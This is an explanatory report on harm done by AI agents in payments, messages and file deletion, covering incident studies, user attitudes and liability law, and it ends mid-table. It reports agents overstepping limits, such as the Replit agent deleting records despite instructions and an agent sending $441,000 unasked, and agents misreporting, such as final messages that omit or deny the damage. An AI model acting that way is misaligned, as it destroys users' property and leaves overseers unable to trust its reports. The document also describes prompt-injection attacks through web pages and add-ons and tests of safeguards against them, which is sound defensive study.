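The Replit agent wiped records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite instructions to change nothing. It then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore them, but he did, according to Fortune (2025). LatestLY reproduces his post saying that "the rollback did work". If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data, so r depended partly on his willingness to check.

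Agents often give a misleading account of the damage they cause. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* use the Replit case to teach students to verify what an agent has done without relying on its report.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports made clear whether the user could undo the harm, it was at least partly permanent in 40% of cases, easy to fix in 31%, and fixable with substantial effort, such as restoring a backup, in 29%. Some agents erased entire drives. One tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" also stands for that folder.

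These shares probably underestimate r, since people are more likely to complain publicly about a lost drive than about a file they restored in a minute. The shares also include leaked passwords and keys, which nobody can make secret again. In 83% of the reports with enough information, users noticed the harm immediately. In another 10%, they noticed only later, when a backup or undo option may have expired.

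In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it only to suggest deletions. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she attributed the failure to the agent losing her instruction when it summarised its conversation history. It is unclear how many emails she got back.

A backup may not restore everything either. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Restoring a backup likewise erases any work done since the backup was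 made.

The best-documented payment error involves Lobstar Wilde, an agent that traded cryptocurrency for its creator, Nik Pash. In February 2026 a stranger on social media asked it for 4 SOL, a small sum of cryptocurrency. The agent instead sent its entire holding of a different token, LOBSTAR, worth $441,000 according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The system had no way to reverse the payment. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

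The size of this loss is uncertain. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 but described them as a gift from strangers, so Pash may not have lost any of his own savings. The case is also a poor guide to bank payments, because few people would give an agent a wallet with no spending limit and no bank to call.

For messages, the loss is usually of privacy or reputation. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which coding agents used employees' accounts to post internal screenshots on public websites. A company can delete such screenshots, but whatever outsiders have already seen is no longer secret. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, r is zero for an email once the recipient reads it, although a follow-up apology may reduce the harm.

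### Why incident counts can't settle the question

Incident databases count failures but not the times an agent did the same thing correctly. Wang and colleagues analysed 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of these, 67 involved coding agents and only 10 involved agents that pay or trade. Agents probably do far more coding, so these counts don't show that paying is safer. If agents had carried out 100 million coding tasks and one million payments, the rates would be 0.67 incidents per million coding tasks and 10 per million payments, making payments about 15 times as risky.

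The same problem affects trends. The catalogue contains 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, or people may have used them more and reported more of what went wrong.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Agent Incident Registry* that their 487 records can't provide failure rates for this reason. Among the incidents in which an AI agent acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents led to real harm, compared with 8% of those with agents that ask for approval. This difference mainly reflects how each group of incidents came to light, so it isn't strong evidence for approval steps. Almost all the records of agents that ask for approval are demonstrations by researchers or reports of security flaws, which rarely harm anyone.

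The records also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 incident records after checking more detailed sources. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the Replit case as "permanent data loss", which would put r at zero, but Lemkin got his data back.

A developer or bank could measure the risk better by counting every payment, message or deletion its agents attempt, and recording how many were wrong, how much users lost as a result and how much they recovered. It would also have to ask users about mistakes, since an agent may not recognise its own.

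### Are people any safer?

People make mistakes too, so the relevant figure is the extra loss from using an agent. Suppose a person would send a $2,000 transfer to the wrong account once in 1,000 attempts and recover a tenth of the money. The person's expected loss is $1.80 per transfer, compared with $9 for the agent in the invented example, so using the agent adds $7.20. If the agent made fewer errors than the person, refusing to use it would increase the expected loss.

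There isn't enough data to make this comparison with real figures. Banks and regulators measure fraud as a share of all payments, while most tests of agents measure failures in situations designed to produce them. Wang and colleagues ran only AI models through their simulations, so it's unclear how many human programmers would also have wiped the Replit database by running the usual tests. Giving people the same tasks would make the comparison much fairer.

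The closest comparison so far is Anthropic's test of how well people and an AI model check actions. The model stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. This shows that a person's approval can be a weaker safeguard than a model's check, but not that an agent makes fewer mistakes than a person.

Headlines can also blame AI for human mistakes. One reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to human error. People can also cause harm by acting on an AI system's output. Kumar and colleagues recorded 36 such incidents, 31 of which led to real harm. Someone who uses AI only for advice avoids an agent's mistaken actions but still risks following bad advice.

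Fraud seems to have caused less of the documented harm than ordinary error. According to Wang and colleagues, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations involved no attacker. But people polled by the Financial Conduct Authority were as worried about fraud as about costly mistakes. Their worry about fraud may still prove justified, because criminals have had little reason to target agents while so few agents can spend money.

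### Where people are too cautious

Small card purchases are the clearest example. Most people in the Visa and Morning Consult poll would not let an agent spend anything without their approval. With the invented figures for the $200 purchase, and a check that costs 50 cents and catches 60% of errors, requiring approval is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than about 4% of purchases wrong. For a $20 grocery order, the error rate would have to exceed about 42%.

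This verdict depends heavily on refunds. If the user can't recover any money, the threshold for the $200 purchase falls to about 0.4%, and many agents might exceed that. Whether r is close to 0.9 depends on the law and the card company, and people who doubt they would be reimbursed have good reason to want the agent to ask for approval. Shopping agents can also make mistakes without an unusual trap. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two shopping simulations produced most of the harm in the control sessions.

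Many people also seem too cautious about letting an agent move money between their own accounts. In Consumer Reports' survey, about as many people were uncomfortable with an agent doing this without approval as with it switching their insurance or credit. But the money stays with its owner, who can usually move it back. The main risk is a missed payment or an overdraft fee, so m is usually a small fraction of the sum transferred. Transfers into accounts with withdrawal penalties are an exception.

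### Where people are too relaxed

Many people take too much risk with files that have no backup. They approve nearly every request from coding agents, and approval fatigue makes their checks less reliable over a long session. A mistaken approval does little harm if version control can restore the file, but it can do serious harm if the only copy is on the user's computer, as some users in the study by Zhong and colleagues found.

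People may also underestimate the risk of an agent that reads both private data and untrusted web pages. An agent may mistake text on a web page for an instruction from its user. If it can also open the user's inbox, it might follow instructions a stranger planted on the page and send the stranger private information. This could happen during research or travel planning, which seem harmless and which few of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents refused help with. The danger is easy to miss when people judge one task at a time, because each permission looks reasonable on its own.

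Waghmare and Sufi tested a safeguard on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent had read data, the safeguard required approval before any action that could send data out, including opening a web page, because a request to a website can carry information. It would have interrupted the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simpler rule that required approval only before the agent changed something would have interrupted 18 of them. The safeguard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The researchers replayed old records, so they couldn't see how agents or attackers would have adapted.

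The risk again varies by model. When Wang and colleagues exposed agents to instructions from untrusted sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of sessions. All five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions when the danger came from add-ons the user had asked them to install. None of the surveys described earlier covers installing add-ons, though a user who refuses to let an agent pay may readily let it install one.

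Saved passwords create a similar risk. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian health portals. The Australian government began investigating the incident in September 2026. When Wang and colleagues simulated it, the five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. It is unclear whether the real access harmed anyone, but a disclosure can't be undone. Someone who lets an agent use their everyday browser may be giving it access to every account they are signed in to.

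### Where people are about right

People have good reason to insist on approving large transfers to others. Even a small p gives a substantial L when the sum is large and the bank can't easily recover it. In Signicat's study, people's reluctance increased with the value of the purchase, as the formula suggests it should.

The students who wanted to see an email before it went to a professor were probably also right. Checking it took little time, the agent might not have known all the context, and they couldn't take the email back once it was sent. The same caution would be excessive for a routine message to a dentist's receptionist, which many people are willing to delegate.

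Requiring a user's approval can reduce the number of tasks agents complete, even when the user makes no mistakes. Wang and colleagues added a simulated user who approved only what the task required, and none of the five models caused any harm in those sessions. However, agents running GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with this safeguard, compared with 40% without a safeguard. A real user would probably let through more tasks and more mistakes.

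### Refusals that don't predict harm

An error rate can't prove a principle-based refusal wrong, because the refusal doesn't depend on how well the agent would perform. A man who writes his own condolence letters may know that an agent would choose better words, but he refuses to delegate them because he thinks his friend deserves sympathy from a person. His reason would still hold if p were zero, so the formula can't show whether he should change his mind.

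Widespread refusal on principle isn't evidence that a task is dangerous. For example, most people called AI improvements to dating profiles dishonest, but few called them risky. Making the software more accurate would not address that objection.

It is often hard to tell which kind of refusal a person is making. Some of the people who rejected every safeguard in the payment polls may greatly overestimate p or underestimate r, and better information could change their minds. Others may have judged the risk correctly but want to decide for themselves how to spend their money.

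## Who bears the loss today when an agent oversteps?

The user usually bears the loss first. A bank can normally treat a payment as authorised if its customer gave an agent the means to pay, and a shop can often hold someone to an order her agent emailed. A person whose agent deletes her files has to restore them herself or prove somebody else owes her compensation. She may have a claim against the agent's supplier, but the supplier's terms often limit how much compensation she can get. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so lawyers mostly apply older rules.

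### Why nobody can sue the agent

In most countries, only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties, be sued or pay damages. AI agents are not legal persons, as Solicitors Journal explains, so a court has to attribute their actions to a person or company. The candidates include the user, the business that deployed the agent, and the developers of the agent and its underlying model.

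The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, started from the same premise in its draft statement on AI harms, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The final version, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), concludes that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special AI regime, as the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. The statement does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

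In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a system failure at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The majority of the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the trading program and rejected Quoine's argument. Relying on the programmer's knowledge suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much harder to do with an AI agent, whose developer may not have foreseen that it would make such a trade.

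### How an agent's act can bind its user

The law of agency determines when one person's acts bind another. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to apply three agency-law doctrines to AI agents: actual authority, apparent authority and ratification. Suppose a traveller lets an AI agent book flights for up to $600 and it buys a $900 ticket.

Actual authority comes from what the traveller has told the agent or allowed it to do. Her instruction gives the agent express authority to spend up to $600, so the $900 ticket falls outside that authority. If the agent had exceeded the limit several times before and she had not objected, the airline could argue that the agent had implied authority to do so again.

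Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes because of something the traveller said or did. If she told a small travel company that her agent handles all her bookings, the $900 purchase may bind her, because the company could not have known about her private limit.

Ratification means approving an act after it has happened. If the traveller learns what the agent has done and takes the flight anyway, a court may treat the purchase as authorised. Someone who experiences delegation regret because an agent acted without asking, but keeps the benefit because the work was good, may lose the right to object.

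### Can software be an agent in the legal sense?

Agency law may not apply directly to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which the agent consents to act for someone else and under that person's control. Software cannot consent, so the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

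Which of these views a court adopts could decide who pays for the $900 ticket. If the software is only an instrument, the purchase is the traveller's own act, and her $600 limit may be no defence against the airline. If the court applies agency law by analogy, she can argue that the agent exceeded its authority and that the airline had no reason to believe it was acting within that authority.

Vicarious liability makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. According to Solicitors Journal, the UKJT considers this doctrine difficult to apply directly to AI because an AI system is not a legal person. But an employer may still be liable if a human employee causes harm by using AI at work.

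The company that provides the software is a legal person, so it can be a customer's legal agent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood warn providers that taking on this role brings fiduciary duties, which require them to put the customer's interests first. A provider whose shopping agent favoured products that earned it a commission might owe its customers compensation.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant named Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in California, claiming that the screening tools it supplied to employers discriminated against him. In 2024 the court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, rejected applicants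 could recover from the vendor as well as from the employer. But the theory relies on discrimination laws that specifically cover an employer's agents, so it may not help someone whose AI shopping agent buys the wrong shoes.

### Unwanted debit payments in the United States

American law limits what a customer loses when a thief uses a debit card. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of federal Regulation E, caps the customer's liability at $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering it is missing. The cap rises to $500 for a later report. A customer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer can also lose everything taken after that period, if the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented it.

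These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers, and giving an agent one's card details may make its transfers authorised. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official comments on the rule, in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone a card or code and permission to make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission. The consumer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

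Suppose a man gives an agent his debit card number to buy a $200 chair, and the agent spends $2,000 on office furniture. The bank can probably make him bear the full $2,000. If a thief had stolen his card and spent the same sum, the man would owe no more than $50, provided he reported the theft promptly.

The CFPB wrote its comment about family members and co-workers, and the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. The man could therefore argue that he never gave his card to a "person". This probably fails, because an unauthorised transfer must also come from a person other than the consumer. If the software is his instrument, he made the transfer himself. If the company that runs the agent made it, he gave his card number to an organisation, which counts as a "person".

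Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* considers the question of whether users or banks bear the loss largely settled in the banks' favour. Goodwin is a law firm that advises payment companies, but the text of the rule supports its reading. The main exception is fraud. If criminals set up a fake shopping agent to collect card numbers, any payments they make are unauthorised, because they obtained the card details by deception. The answer is less clear if a genuine agent reads a malicious web page and sends the criminals money. The criminals never held the card details, and the bank can argue that the customer's chosen agent made the payment.

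### Credit cards and chargebacks

Credit card users also owe at most $50 for unauthorised use, under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. They usually owe nothing if a thief uses only the card number online. But a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. As with debit cards, a cardholder who gives someone the card must pay for that person's overspending until the cardholder notifies the card company.

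Cardholders have a second protection that applies whether or not the payment was authorised. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lets them dispute charges for goods they did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. The cardholder must give written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The card company must then resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, the cardholder may withhold the disputed amount, and the company may not report it as a missed payment.

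This protection works much better against a shop's mistakes than against an agent's. If an agent orders one lamp and the shop sends ten, the shop has delivered the wrong quantity, but if the agent orders ten by mistake and ten arrive, the shop has delivered what it agreed to. The customer could refuse the parcel and claim that he never accepted the goods, but the CFPB's example concerns goods that didn't match the contract. Complaints about the quality of accepted goods don't qualify.

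When a dispute succeeds, the card company can often recover the money through a chargeback, which takes it from the shop's bank and ultimately from the shop. The shop can resist by showing that the customer authorised the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* points out that this is difficult when software placed the order. Google has proposed a technical standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, that would record the user's instructions in one signed file and the contents of the basket in another. Comparing the files could show that an agent exceeded a $200 limit. The same record would defeat a dispute from a customer who set no limit and later regretted the purchase.

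Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, verify users' instructions and keep records of each transaction, according to Goodwin. A shop that loses a chargeback may try to recover the money from the company behind the agent. Large retailers can insist on contracts that allow this, but small shops are less likely to have the bargaining power.

The $200 purchase example in the previous section assumed that the user recovers 90% of the cost of a mistake. The law does not guarantee close to that much when the agent is at fault, so recovery depends on the shop's returns policy or on a card company refunding more than the rules require. People who want to approve each purchase because they doubt they would get a refund are therefore mostly right about their legal position.

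### Wire transfers

Businesses have even less protection when they pay by wire. All states have nearly identical laws on these payments. Under Arizona's version, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment binds the customer "whether or not authorized".

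An agent that holds a company's security codes will normally pass the bank's checks, so the company bears the loss if the agent pays the wrong supplier. But the bank must also follow any written instruction from the company that limits which payment orders it may accept. For example, the company could instruct the bank to reject any transfer above $10,000 unless the finance director confirms it by phone. If the bank ignored that instruction, it could not rely on its security checks to make the company bear the loss.

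### Refunds in the United Kingdom

British banks must refund unauthorised payments unless they can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that even when an AI system chose the goods, a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank, usually by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint. If the bank should have required this authentication and didn't, it generally has to refund the customer.

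If a customer hands over a card and PIN without restrictions, later payments can count as authorised, as in the United States. But Coyle notes that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks, often sides with customers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud.

Britain also protects people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims, initially up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. The scheme does not cover honest mistakes, such as an agent paying the wrong plumber.

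Coyle identifies a gap when a criminal deceives an agent rather than its user. For example, a criminal might use a fake invoice to trick a woman's agent into paying £3,000 from her account. She authorised the agent but never saw the invoice, so it is unclear whether anybody deceived her. It is also unclear how to judge whether she took enough care. If she had read the invoice and paid it herself, she would have had a much stronger claim. An approval step can therefore improve a customer's legal position even if she misses the fraud.

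### Claims against the company behind the agent

The rules above divide losses between customers, banks and shops, but they don't settle whether the user can recover money from the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin calls this "where the real risk lives", because the answer depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

If the user selected "refundable tickets only" and the agent bought a non-refundable one, the company has probably broken its promise. Goodwin gives a harder example in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an unspoken condition, and the company can reply that she could have specified a longer connection.

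According to Coyle, most such failures in Britain would count as poor performance of a service. The remedies are to repeat the service or reduce its price, which may be worth little if the agent costs £20 a month and the ticket cost £900. A company that presents its agent as neutral but designs it to favour expensive options could also face a claim for misrepresentation.

### When an agent's message makes a contract

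An agent can commit its user to a contract by email. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the definition of "electronic agent" is broad enough for modern AI agents, but notes that courts still have to decide when an action is attributable to someone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have enacted, goes further and recognises contracts between two electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms.

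Suppose a woman asks her agent to find out what a builder would charge for a new kitchen, and the agent emails the builder, "We accept your quote". The email comes from her own address, and the builder has no reason to doubt it. A court could treat the email as hers or find that the agent had apparent authority, and either way she would have a contract she did not want.

UETA gives people a right to undo some errors, but it probably won't help her. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, the right covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", and only if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A shopper who types 10 instead of 1 into a seller's chat window may be able to cancel if the seller's software never asked for confirmation. The shopper must also report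 the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as the seller instructs, and not have benefited from them.

Stern and Greenwood interpret the right more broadly, as letting customers reverse a purchase when their own shopping agent makes a mistake, such as ordering 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and the provider gave them no chance to correct it. That would be a strong protection, since contracts can't remove it. But the wording requires an error by the individual, and here the software made it. The seller may also have no connection with the shopping agent, and would then bear the loss from a missing confirmation step it could not have added.

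The right may be more useful to people who deal with someone else's agent. If the woman used an agent to sell her bicycle and the agent gave buyers no way to correct an order, a buyer who made a typing error might be able to cancel the sale.

An agent's own mistakes fall under the ordinary law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that should have caught them. One party's mistake can release that party from a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a serious effect, and was not a risk that party bore. It must also be true either that the other side had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

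Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent's booking note mentions the Texas conference, the hotel arguably should have noticed the mistake. Without the note, the customer would have a much weaker case. The hotel could also argue that anyone who uses an agent accepts the risk that the agent will misunderstand.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

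Businesses are unlikely to avoid responsibility for what their software tells customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused his claim. Air Canada argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. According to the law firm Lerners, the airline also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

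The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in February 2024. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. If Air Canada had let the chatbot issue refunds and it had sent one by mistake, the airline would have had to recover money from a customer, which raises different questions. Still, later authorities take a similar view. According to Legal IT Insider, the UKJT also concludes that a business cannot escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information.

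Most unwanted personal messages do not lead to a lawsuit. A friend who feels hurt by an automatic condolence note has usually suffered no loss that a court would compensate. But if a message reveals medical details or falsely accuses somebody of theft, the person it concerns may be able to sue for breach of privacy or defamation. The user would then be the most obvious defendant, since the message went out in her name.

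### Deleted files

There is no equivalent of a chargeback for lost data. A customer who loses files has to look first at the contract with the agent's vendor. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, vendors may disclaim liability, limit damages and require a human to supervise the agent. If the contract requires supervision, a customer who turned off the approval steps may have weakened their claim.

A liability cap can make even a good claim almost worthless. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and the contract limits the company's liability to the past year's fees. If the agent negligently destroys $5,000 worth of her work, she can recover at most $240 under the contract. Some countries restrict such terms in consumer contracts. Coyle notes, for example, that British rules on unfair terms may apply.

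Similar terms apply between the company and the developer of the AI model. Stern and Greenwood found that many model developers place much of the liability on the companies that build agents, sometimes with no upper limit. A small company may therefore owe its customers compensation for a mistake by a model it did not build and have no way to recover the money.

Someone without a contract may have to sue for negligence, for example a client whose files were deleted when a freelancer's employee used an agent. The client would need to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a foreseeable loss. Solicitors Journal notes that this is hard to prove when an agent behaves unpredictably and nobody can reconstruct why. Agents' final reports also often leave out the damage or state that there was none, so the client would need independent logs.

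If the database deleted in the Replit case had been impossible to restore, Jason Lemkin could have argued that a careful developer would have separated the test database from the live one. Replit could have replied that he should have kept a backup. American courts often reduce damages when the claimant was also at fault. They disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage or as a purely financial loss, which is harder to recover in negligence. A claim against the developer of the underlying model would be more difficult to win. In the UKJT's view, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen.

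### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for private individuals to recover the cost of lost data. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software and AI systems as products. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some circumstances the court presumes the defect or the causal link unless the manufacturer disproves it.

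The type of loss is crucial. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, as long as the claimant does not use the data for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. The three running cases therefore have different outcomes:

- **Payment:** If a defective agent sends €2,000 to the wrong account, the loss is purely financial and the directive does not apply.
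- **Message:** If an agent reveals a secret or agrees to an expensive contract, the directive does not apply to the resulting loss of privacy or money.
- **Deletion:** If a defective agent destroys a family's holiday photos, the manufacturer must compensate them for the material loss, including the cost of recovering the files. A designer who loses her clients' drawings gets nothing under the directive, even if she also used them privately.

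A family that can restore its photos from a free backup may have no material loss to claim. Manufacturers can't exclude or limit their liability under the directive by contract, so the $240 cap in the earlier example would not protect them against a claim the directive covers.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A directive does not by itself allow one private party to sue another, so in a country that misses the deadline, the family would have to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. Agents on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, and companies and claimants may well disagree about when an update is large enough to count as a new product.

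Britain has not adopted the directive. Coyle writes that strict product liability there is still largely limited to physical goods and does not generally cover AI services.

### Blaming the software or its user

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone automatically liable. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether the claimant was partly to blame. Because the law covers anyone who "used" an AI system, it also applies to private individuals. If a man's agent deletes his neighbour's files, he can't defend himself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but he can argue that he had no reason to expect the deletion.

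*Amazon v. Perplexity* raises the related question of who acts when an agent uses a website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued.

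The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant could not operate independently and relied partly on the user's direction. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal. The court refused on 10 September, according to the trade site Everything-PR, and the case went back to the district court.

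The ruling protects Perplexity for now, but if the assistant's actions on Amazon count as the user's, a shop or bank may argue that the user also made any mistaken purchase. However, the judges were interpreting computer intrusion laws and limited their decision to the facts before them, Retail Insight Network reports. They did not decide who pays when the assistant buys the wrong item. A software industry association that supported Amazon's request for a rehearing complained that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

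### Who pays first and who may recover

The table assumes that the user gave the agent access to the account or files and had not withdrawn it. The entry for fraud against an agent is the least certain.

| Loss | Who bears it first | Who may recover from whom |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overspends with a US debit card | User | User from the shop if it accepts returns, or from the agent's provider if it broke the contract |
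| The agent buys the wrong item with a US credit card | User, who may withhold payment during a valid dispute | If the dispute succeeds, the card company from the shop, and the shop from the agent's provider if their contract allows it |
| A company's agent sends a wire to the wrong supplier | The company | The company from the recipient, or from the agent's provider under their contract |
| A fraudster tricks a person into making a UK bank transfer | The person, until the banks reimburse most victims up to a limit | The person from the sending bank, which shares the cost with the receiving bank |
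| A fraudster tricks an agent into making a UK bank transfer | Probably the user | User from the bank if the reimbursement scheme applies, which is unclear |
| The agent accepts a contract by email | User | User from the agent's provider; the user may escape the contract if the other side should have noticed the mistake |
| A company's chatbot misinforms a customer | Customer | Customer from the company, and the company from its software vendor under their contract |
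| The agent deletes its user's files | User | User from the agent's provider, often up to a cap; in the EU, from the manufacturer if a new product was defective and the data was private |
| The agent deletes somebody else's files | The owner of the files | Owner from the user or the user's employer, who may then claim against the agent's provider |

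## How should liability law use these judgments?

Courts can treat people's refusal to delegate a task as evidence of what an agent should have done, and lawmakers can use it to set defaults for users who give no clear instructions. These refusals are a weaker guide to who should pay for a mistake, because people also refuse to delegate tasks for reasons unrelated to risk. For that question, it matters more whether anyone could undo the action and who could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

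### Where public judgment already counts

Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Some American states use a similar test, based on whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the EU test, the court decides what people are entitled to expect, so a survey showing that most people expect an approval step would help a claimant but not settle the case.

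In negligence cases, courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position. What most people do is evidence of what is reasonable, but a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though radios were not yet standard in the industry. So a programmer who approves a deletion without reading the request can't escape liability just because many colleagues do the same.

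Public judgment also affects what a user has authorised. An explicit instruction normally determines this, but "find me a flight to Rome" could be a request to search or to buy. Most people in the Visa and Morning Consult poll would not let an agent spend anything without approval, which is a reason to interpret the request as permission only to search. This argument is stronger against the agent's provider than against the airline, which sees only the booking.

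### An email without a preview

American courts also use a risk-utility test for product design, which weighs the harm a safer design would prevent against its cost. Under this test, a design that omits an approval step is defective if the harm the step would prevent exceeds its cost. This resembles the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile.

Suppose an agent sends an email without a preview and the message costs its user $300. The consumer expectations test seems to favour the user, since 18 of the 20 students who tried OpenClaw wanted a preview. But the developer could reply that it advertised an agent that sends email by itself. And if most agents send messages without a preview for a few years, people may stop expecting one, and the test would then protect them less even if the practice were no safer.

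The risk-utility test depends less on habit. With the invented figures used earlier, a preview of this email is worthwhile even if it catches only 13.6% of errors, so the agent should offer one. For a message to a dentist's receptionist, a 3% chance of a $10 mistake gives an average loss of 30 cents, so even a preview that caught every error would not justify the 50 cents a check costs.

However, the developer holds most of the data needed for the risk-utility test, and the test gives no weight to people's wish to approve their own messages for reasons other than safety. California lets claimants use either test, but limits the consumer expectations test to products that ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. Few people have much experience of AI agents, so the risk-utility test is probably the better guide for now. Neither test guarantees compensation, since product liability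 law often excludes purely financial losses.

### Whom people blame

People blame the user much more if the user chose the harmful method. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American adults to rate blame from 0 to 100 after reading about an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts. Between 50 and 60 people read each version of the story.

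| What the user told the AI to do | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
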